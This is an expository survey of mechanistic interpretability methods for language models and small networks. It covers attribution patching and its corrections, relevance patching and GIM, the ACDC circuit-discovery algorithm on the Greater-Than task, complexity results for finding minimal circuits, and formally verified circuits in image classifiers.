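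On the Barcelona prompt, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement for attention components, while GradDrop mainly improved the estimates for a few neurons. To check whether cancellation had hidden the three worst cases, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, far above the median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect, which fits the cancellation explanation well. The third had no direct effect. Its indirect paths may have cancelled each other, but the ratio cannot show that.

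### Checking the candidates

With either repair, the scores are still estimates. Kramár and colleagues present attribution patching as a filter to apply before exact patching. In the step they call verification, the researcher patches components one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Verification takes one forward pass per component for each prompt pair. It removes components with inflated scores, but it can't recover a component ranked so low that the researcher never patches it.

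They therefore judged each method by how many forward passes it takes to verify all of the K most important components, for different values of K. If one of the true top ten is 500th in the estimated ranking, finding all ten takes 500 patches plus the compute for the estimates, compared with ten patches for a perfect ranking.

The comparison included several ways of speeding up exact patching. Most rely on the assumption that the effect of patching a group of components is about the sum of their separate effects.

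| Method | How it ranks components | Cost before verification, per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | no ranking | none |
| Subsampling | patches random subsets and compares those with and without each component | one forward pass per subset |
| Blocks | patches fixed groups, then searches the strongest groups first | one forward pass per group |
| Hierarchical | splits strong groups into three repeatedly | depends on the results |
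| Attribution patching | uses the gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| With the QK fix | recomputes the softmax first | under 2 more forward |
| AtP* | adds GradDrop | 36 more backward in Pythia-12B |

Reusing intermediate results can cut the compute GradDrop needs roughly in half. Subsampling is the only method here whose compute doesn't have to grow with the number of prompt pairs, because each subset can use a different pair.

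The group methods can require very few patches. If only one component in a million had any effect, repeatedly splitting groups into three would find it in about 38 patches. In practice, many components have some effect, and a large group can look important even when none of its components is.

In Pythia-12B, attribution patching found the top components with much less compute than any of the group methods, which beat random order. AtP* did even better when the goal was to find every top component. The curves for finding only 90% of them showed that AtP* had missed just a small minority. AtP* needs extra backward passes, which put it at a disadvantage when the list of candidates is short, and it looked worse than the QK fix alone on a summary that averaged over lists of different lengths.

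These results came from prompts chosen to isolate one behaviour, which might favour a linear estimate. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested attribution patching on a pair of unrelated passages, where it did only somewhat worse. They also tested it on 120 prompt pairs from the name task and 100 pairs in which the model must choose between "a" and "an". GradDrop helped less on these larger sets, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair and, for many prompts, the QK fix for attention components and the plain method for neurons.

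AtP* ranked components notably worse on the name task when the researchers measured effects by denoising, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

Later timings on another model show the same trade-off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports scores for the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B on the name task. Exact patching took 125 seconds per layer, and attribution patching took 0.29 seconds. This speedup of about 430-fold is smaller than the roughly 3,600-fold that counting passes would suggest, probably because exact patches can run in batches. The estimates' total error was 1.47% of the total size of the effects. Verifying the highest scores reduced it to 1.292%, and ranking by AtP* before verifying reduced it only slightly further, to 1.286%.

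### Bounding what the ranking missed

In these experiments, the researchers knew which components a ranking had missed because they had patched everything. Anyone using the method to save compute lacks that information. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical test that limits how large a missed effect could be:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability such as 1%. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect.
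3. Repeat many times. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets that contain it.
4. Find the smallest threshold for which the data rule out, at a chosen confidence level, that any of these components has an effect that large.

If subsets that include a neuron have an average effect of 0.030 and subsets that exclude it have an average effect of 0.010, the neuron's estimated effect is 0.020. If the standard error of that estimate is 0.004, the effect is below about 0.029 with 99% confidence. The highest such limit among the components is the bound for the whole group. Every forward pass contributes to the estimates for all the components at once, so the test is practical even for millions of neurons.

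On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed a fairly large effect, the bound settled near that effect's true size reasonably early. On a set of prompts with no large miss, the bound kept falling with more samples. The test also took much less compute on this set than verifying 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the error in a component's estimate is the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A probability of 1% keeps this error small unless the interactions are strong or mostly have the same sign. The 118 heads outside the name circuit are a reason for caution because their effect changes sign once the circuit is corrupted, although they belong to a much smaller model. The test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly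 normally distributed. This tended to hold when the researchers checked it, and they suggest a resampling test that needs more computation for cases where it may not.

### What a score is evidence for

Attribution patching produces a ranked list of candidate components. Nanda calls the method exploratory, "not a confirmatory technique", and recommends checking the top candidates with exact patches. A candidate that passes this check is as well supported as any other patching result, and the result still depends on the prompts, the metric and the direction of the patch. The unchecked scores are still predictions. Kramár and colleagues evaluated the order of the components, not the size of the estimates, so their results don't justify reporting an unchecked score as an effect size.

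After verification and the subset test, a researcher can report the exact patching effects of the 1,024 highest-ranked components on these prompts and, if effects are roughly additive, state with 99% confidence that no other component has an effect above the stated bound. Together, these results cover the whole model, but only for effects that exact patching could detect one component at a time. They miss any component whose backup fully compensates when it is patched.

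Without the subset test, a low score is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the name circuit, ranks seventh of 144 heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who used exact patching to check only the top 20 heads by attribution score would have missed it. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to a patch, because the QK fix still treats that response as linear. They correct the estimates by adding the curvature term that attribution patching drops.

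## Correcting attribution estimates with curvature and a few exact measurements

Attribution patching gives inaccurate estimates when the metric's slope changes between the clean and corrupted activations, so the most direct correction is to compute the slope at more points.

### Averaging the slope along the path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's prediction among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. The paper illustrates saturation with a function that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its slope at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient computed there attributes none of this change to x. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope over the interval, 0.5, by the change in x, 2, which gives the true change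 of 1.

For a component whose activation moves from a to a′, the formula is

effect = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + t(a′ − a)) dt

where ∇f is the gradient of the metric and t runs from 0 at the clean activation to 1 at the corrupted one. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result equals f(a′) − f(a), the exact patching effect. In practice, researchers average the gradient over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number at 20 to 300.

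Applying integrated gradients to one component at a time takes more compute than exact patching. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate the total at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching measures the same 1,024 effects in 1,024 forward passes. Integrated gradients saves compute only if all components move along the path together, as they do when researchers use it to score edges. Each gradient then also reflects changes in the other components, so the result is not the effect of one component alone.

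### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang instead keep one more term of the Taylor expansion. Let δ be the change in activation, a′ − a, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. The error of attribution patching is

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The quantity δᵀHδ is the metric's curvature in the direction of the patch. If the curvature changes at a bounded rate, the remainder grows no faster than the cube of the patch's size.

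The correction can be computed with two backward passes, without forming the full matrix H. The first is the usual backward pass, which gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient with δ is a single number, and the second pass differentiates that number to give the vector Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with δ.

The second backward pass must run through all the later layers. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which has a simple formula, would take less computation. But in three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

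Even the right curvature can mislead if the patch is large. Suppose the input to a sigmoid moves from 1 to −1, which lowers its output from 0.731 to 0.269, a change of −0.462:

- The slope at 1 is 0.197, so the first-order estimate is 0.197 × (−2) = −0.393.
- The second derivative at 1 is −0.091, so the curvature term is ½ × (−0.091) × (−2)² = −0.182.
- Together they give −0.575, which overshoots and is further from the truth than the first estimate.

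The correction has the right sign but assumes that the curvature at 1 stays constant down to −1. The sigmoid's curvature shrinks to zero at 0 and then changes sign. Splitting the patch into smaller steps, with a new slope and curvature for each, reduces the error. The half step from 1 to 0 gives −0.242 and the half step from 0 to −1 gives −0.250, for a total of −0.492.

| Method | Estimate | Size of error |
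|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.393 | 0.069 |
| One second-order step | −0.575 | 0.113 |
| Two second-order steps | −0.492 | 0.030 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.467 | 0.005 |
| Average of the slopes at 0.5 and −0.5 | −0.470 | 0.008 |

In general, the limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

The same thing happens in language models. Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For attention heads, they report:

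| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too expensive |

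In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step more than doubles the error, and even five steps reduce it only slightly below its original value. The results for factual recall are harder to explain. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods still have errors of about 41%, although they should approach the exact effect with enough steps or points. On Pythia-410M, raising the number of points for integrated gradients from 10 to 35 didn't help. Something other than curvature probably causes much of the remaining error.

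For neurons, researchers can avoid most of the error without a correction or extra compute by patching the output of the activation function instead of its input, as Kramár and colleagues did. The exact effect is the same either way, because the function turns the corrupted input into the corrupted output. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for input patches and 4.3% for output patches. The curvature correction lowered the error for input patches only to 11.7%.

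### The price of curvature

An extra backward pass adds little compute per component only if many components share it. Zhang and Wang describe a single calculation that corrects every component at once, and report that it raises the time per prompt in Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. But when all components move together, the second derivative also includes the interactions between them, whereas the exact effect of patching one component depends only on that component's own curvature.

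These interactions can be very large. Zhang and colleagues measured them on the name task in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with the other heads was 77 times its own curvature. Removing the interactions requires a separate calculation for each component, with one forward and two backward passes, which is more computation than the single forward pass needed to patch that component exactly.

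Timings show the same problem. In Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, and exact patches can run in batches. In Gemma-2-9B, a four-step correction of 256 neurons took about 132 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. Exact patching is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants accurate single effects for a short list of components.

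### A score for unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, which despite its name is higher for less reliable estimates:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

In the sigmoid example, it is 0.182 / 0.393 = 0.46, above the threshold of 0.3 at which they flag an estimate.

They tested how well the score detects estimates that are off by more than 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At the 0.3 threshold, the score caught 89% of these bad estimates (its recall), and 36% of the estimates it flagged were actually bad (its precision). Out of every 100 components, about 16 had a bad estimate, and the score flagged 40, including 14 of those 16.

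Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows how the reliability score can help. The head's true effect is 0.765, which ranks 7th, but attribution patching's first-order estimate is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold.

Computing the score takes the same curvature calculation as the one-step correction, so flagging components first saves no compute if only a one-step correction follows. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only flagged heads in GPT-2 gives 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, which is possible only if the scores take much less compute than the corrections. Flagging makes more sense when the next step takes a lot of compute, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch on a long prompt.

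### Correcting many estimates with a few patches

Exact patches can improve more than the estimates they replace. Each one also reveals how wrong the corresponding estimate was, and errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses this pattern to correct components that nobody has patched. For the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, it works as follows:

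1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find the median error of their estimates.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact values for all 256 patched neurons.
5. Add the median error to every remaining estimate.

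If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the median would be 0.03 and the mean 0.206. Shifting the estimates by the mean would make thousands of ordinary ones less accurate because of one unusual neuron.

The sample must represent typical neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the error.

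Compared with spending the same running time on exact patches for the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on the name task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. The gains were 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of a layer's neurons. The evidence is weakest for the name task in Qwen3-32B, because that test used only ten prompts.

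These gains are percentages of an error that was already small. In one comparison, verifying the largest estimates left an error of 1.292% of the total size of the effects, while Guided-AP left 0.952%. Scoring the same estimates with more precise arithmetic also reduced the gains on Gemma-2-9B to between 10 and 23%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which doesn't change their order from lowest to highest, so it is more useful for measuring the sizes of many effects than for finding the most important neurons.

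The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the error on the name task below 1%, while verification took 16.37. On subject-verb agreement, verification reached the same target in 0.43 seconds with 32 patches, while Guided-AP took 1.25. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

### Learning from earlier prompts

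The error in a component's estimate also tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 1,600 exact patches on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, across 50 prompts for each task. They used the errors to choose which heads to patch on later prompts. They also corrected each head's estimated average effect over many prompts by adding its average known error, which required no new patches.

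On factual completion, correcting the averages reduced their error by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. Averaging the exact effects alone, without the attribution estimates, gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them for correction. The exact patches covered only a few prompts for each head, while attribution patching gave an estimate for every prompt.

The preparation is worthwhile only for analyses of many prompts. Where correcting averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to recover the compute used in preparation. For choosing which heads to patch, with 16 patches per prompt, it would take 1,900 to 24,000. For a study of 100 prompts, extra exact patches are the better use of compute.

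Correction can also make averages less accurate. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised their error by 52%, probably because the 1,600 patches went to heads with large estimates on each prompt. A head's error on prompts where its estimate is large may differ from its error on typical prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.02 and the correction is 0.05, the remaining error is −0.03, which is larger in magnitude than the original.

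### Changing the backward pass

Researchers can replace the gradient with a rule that handles non-linear steps better, rather than measure errors afterward. Relevance patching does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces an output back through a network and is designed to keep the total credit constant from layer to layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from this technique. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

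The backward pass treats some quantities as constants. One is the scaling factor in layer normalisation, as Nanda suggested for the residual stream. Another is part of the activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds that factor at its clean value.

Suppose x moves from −1 to 1, which raises the output from −0.159 to 0.841, a change of 1.000. The slope at −1 is −0.083, so attribution patching predicts −0.167, which has the wrong sign. The constant factor is 0.159, so relevance patching predicts 0.159 × 2 = 0.317, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the true change.

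Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 name prompts in eight models. Some of the correlations were:

| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
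| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

Relevance patching takes almost no extra compute and greatly improves the estimates for MLPs in the GPT-2 models. It performs much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. The researcher must also choose suitable rules for each architecture.

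### When the single effect is the wrong target

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) also changes the backward pass, but it is designed to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*).

The main example is attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions that both carry the value 1, and ignores a third position whose value is 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If one of the two positions has its attention score removed, the softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores are removed. The gradient for each score is also zero, because any weight that one position gains comes from the other, which carries the same value.

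Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone would not save the prisoner, so someone who tests one soldier at a time would conclude that neither caused the death.

GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It flattens the attention weights before computing the softmax gradient. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third position, which carries a different value, then counts for more, and this keeps the gradient from vanishing.
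- It holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, as relevance patching does.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360 because it counts the input's contribution twice.

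Whether these changes help depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the self-repair example, the exact effect of removing one score alone is zero, so any method that gives that score a large value gets this effect wrong. Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2, the error on the top five heads rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, however, GIM lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

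Joint effects matter more in a circuit test, because it corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares methods by building circuits of increasing size from each method's edge scores and averaging their faithfulness. GIM averaged 2.13 across the benchmark's models and tasks, compared with 1.56 for the best competing method with results for all of them, a version of integrated gradients for edges. Circuits score higher on this measure if they leave out harmful edges and so outperform the full model. On a measure that penalises any departure from the full model, the two methods did about equally well.

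GIM's softmax change assumes that a patch always affects all the interacting attention scores, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may be false for some inputs and models.

Accurate single effects therefore don't establish that a set of components works as a circuit. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Guided-AP, which estimates single effects and their averages. The benchmark includes circuits built from exact patches of one edge at a time, which have no estimation error, but they don't always score higher than GIM. On the name task, exact patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24 in GPT-2 small, but exact patching scored 1.21 and GIM 2.02 in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions in the Qwen model, exact patching scored 0.85 and GIM 2.47.

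## Automatic search with exact interventions: ACDC on the Greater-Than task

Scoring edges in isolation ignores how they act together. Conmy and colleagues' Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) algorithm partly avoids this problem by leaving each removed edge out while it tests the next one. ACDC measures every effect by intervening, so it has no estimation error, but the circuit it returns can still be far from the best one.

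### The Greater-Than task

The best-known test of ACDC uses a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien devised in 2023. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a two-digit number above 17. The metric is the total probability of the endings above 17 minus that of the others. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is correct.

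Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit for this task by hand. Early components and some attention heads pick out the "17", and MLPs in the late layers raise the logits of larger numbers. Conmy and colleagues listed the circuit's 262 edges as a reference for checking ACDC. With all other edges corrupted, the circuit gives a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model.

The list of 262 edges is only an approximate ground truth. Where the original circuit connects two groups of components, Conmy and colleagues usually connected every member of one group to every member of the other. They also left out many early inputs to the heads' queries, which would have made up more than half of the circuit.

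### The algorithm

ACDC normally scores a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL divergence = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the full model's probability for a token, q is the circuit's probability for it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

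The researcher supplies a graph of the model, a set of prompt pairs and a threshold τ. ACDC then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save all activations. Start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next component and go through the edges that enter it, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. Remove one edge by giving it its corrupted value. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too. Run the clean prompts and compute the KL divergence.
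5. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
6. Repeat until no components are left.

Working backwards saves compute. By the time ACDC reaches a component, it has tested all of that component's outgoing edges. If it has removed them all, the component can't affect the output, so ACDC can remove its incoming edges without testing them.

Testing an edge takes one forward pass per prompt pair, so testing every edge takes as many passes as patching each one separately. One run on the name task, with 50 prompts and without splitting heads into queries, keys and values, took 8 minutes on a single GPU. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

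The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it limits the total increase only loosely. The divergence starts at zero and its final value is the sum of the changes from all removals, so it is guaranteed only to stay below τ times the number of removals. With 32,000 removals and a threshold of 0.0575, that limit is 1,840, which is too high to be useful. A researcher therefore has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

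### The 68 edges

For the headline result on Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the probability difference and set the threshold to 0.01585. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which previous work had already found. These edges include all five types of component in the hand-built circuit.

ACDC thus returned no false positives, but it found only about a quarter of the answer key's 262 edges. The answer key probably contains unnecessary edges, so ACDC may have missed less than three quarters of the mechanism.

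ACDC has also helped with a behaviour that nobody had yet explained. Mathwin and colleagues (2023) applied it to prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small completes with "he". In the resulting circuit, the layer 7 MLP at the word "is" has more incoming edges than any other component, although "is" itself carries no information about gender. The researchers then used path patching to confirm that information passes through this position.

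### Comparison with two other methods

Conmy and colleagues adapted two pruning methods to compare with ACDC. Subnetwork probing gives each component a trainable weight between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with a penalty for keeping many components. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient estimate and keeps the highest-ranked ones. In the adapted version, this estimate is the absolute value of the attribution patching score.

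Changing a method's threshold or penalty changes the size of the circuit it finds. Each setting gives one point on a curve, which plots the share of the answer key's edges that the method finds against the share of other edges it includes. The area under the curve is 1 if the method can find all the right edges without any wrong ones. Conmy and colleagues interpolated pessimistically between the points, so a method that yields few useful circuits can score below 0.5, the expected area for a random ranking.

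| Task and score | Value on removed edges | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than, probability difference | corrupted | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | zero | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Names, KL divergence | corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Names, logit difference | corrupted | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
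| Names, KL divergence | zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Compiled model, proportions | corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Compiled model, proportions | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Compiled model, reversal | corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Compiled model, reversal | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC did best on both GPT-2 tasks with KL divergence and corrupted values, and worst on both when it optimised the task's own metric. The 68-edge circuit came from optimising a task metric, so the headline result depends on one good threshold in a setting where ACDC was otherwise unreliable. One problem with task metrics is that a search can raise them above the full model's score by removing components that work against the right answer.

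The compiled models are the only ones here whose correct circuits are known for certain. Researchers made them with tracr, which turns a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One model computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced the values on removed edges with zeros. It failed on both when it used values from other prompts instead. But zeros gave worse results than corrupted values on Greater-Than and the name task, so the results on the compiled models don't show which replacement to use in a language model.

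The threshold also changes which kinds of component ACDC finds. On the name task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified, but no negative name movers. These appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, which gave 443 edges and several heads outside the known circuit. When ACDC optimised the logit difference, it never found the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score.

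The order of the tests matters too. In a two-layer model that repeats earlier sequences, ACDC found better circuits when it tested the heads in each layer from lowest to highest number. Conmy and colleagues used the opposite order in their other experiments. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a researcher studying a new model would have no basis for choosing an order.

### Exact steps, inexact search

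Redundant edges show why the order matters. Suppose a component computes

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 when at least one of them is 1. This makes the component an OR gate. Let both inputs be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when removed.

Removing either x or y alone leaves the output at 1. A method that scores the two edges separately therefore measures an exact effect of zero for each and drops both, which makes the output fall to 0. ACDC tests x first, finds no change and removes it. When it then tests y, the output falls to 0, so it keeps y. If it tested y first, it would keep x.

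Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads that they built to contain an OR gate. ACDC kept one of the heads. Subnetwork probing also kept one, along with several unnecessary components. Head importance scoring kept neither, because the ReLU is on its flat side when both inputs are 1, so the gradient is zero for both.

Keeping one input is the best possible answer if the aim is to find the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, but it means ACDC misses half of the parts that can produce the behaviour. The backup heads in the name circuit are a real example of this redundancy.

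ACDC can also keep too much. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the exclusive or (XOR) of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two equal components cancel, so the output equals x₂, and v₁ alone would be enough to produce it.

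A search that removes one component at a time cannot find the smallest circuit here, which is v₁ alone. Components v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so removing any one of these four changes the output. Removing v₁ loses the answer itself. The search can therefore remove only v₆, and it stops with five components instead of one, even though its measurements are again exact. To reach the smallest circuit, it would have to remove v₂ and v₃ together, then v₄ and v₅ together.

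### How hard the best circuit is to find

A better search would have to test groups of components, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any algorithm could avoid this growth. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a component.

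Adolfi and colleagues studied a basic problem in which an algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit. It must find a set of neurons within the limit that produces the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are set to zero, or report that no such set exists. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

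The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs means ruling out a disagreement anywhere, which is itself a hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the prompts researchers used to find them but fail on others.

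The problem stays hard even for shallow networks and small circuits. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage of it the researcher chooses. Searching for a small set of neurons to patch, rather than set to zero, is just as hard.

An efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it. Binary search finds one by putting the components in some order and removing the first half together. If the behaviour remains, it removes half of the rest as well, and if not, it restores half of what it removed. It repeats this until it finds a point where removing the first k components preserves the behaviour but removing one more breaks it. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests.

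The guarantee is weak, because every component except the known one could be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find minimal ones in general, since it runs in polynomial time. They think this explains why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why its performance varies so much between tasks.

These are worst-case results. A particular trained network may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The single-input problem, like every NP-complete problem, can also be translated into a logic problem for general-purpose solvers, which often do well on large cases, though without a guarantee of speed.

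One of their more encouraging results is that checking a small set of neurons for redundancy is feasible. This means checking whether the network's output survives the removal of any group of neurons from the set, which is hard in general. Wang and colleagues faced a similar limit in their completeness test.

### Proofs over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues remove components one at a time, as ACDC does, but permit a removal only if software can prove that the circuit stays within a fixed distance δ of the full network. Because the limit applies to the circuit as a whole, small losses cannot add up as they can in ACDC.

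The proof covers infinitely many inputs. The researcher chooses some reference images and a radius, and the software must show that the circuit and the network agree to within δ on every image within that radius. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. An existing verification program then computes bounds on the difference between the two outputs.

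A second kind of proof shows that the circuit stays within δ of the network when the removed components are set to any values they could take on inputs in the chosen range. Ordinary methods set them to zero, to an average or to their values on a few other inputs.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers, with neurons as the components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. For comparison, they ran the same loop with a test on sampled inputs, then checked whether each resulting circuit held over the whole range:

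| Dataset | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Components kept with samples | Components kept with proofs | Sample-based circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

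The proven circuits hold in every case by construction and are only slightly larger, but finding them took thousands of times longer. Proving that a circuit holds across the values of its removed components took up to 90 minutes. Between a third and two thirds of the circuits found by replacing removed components with zeros or averages passed this check.

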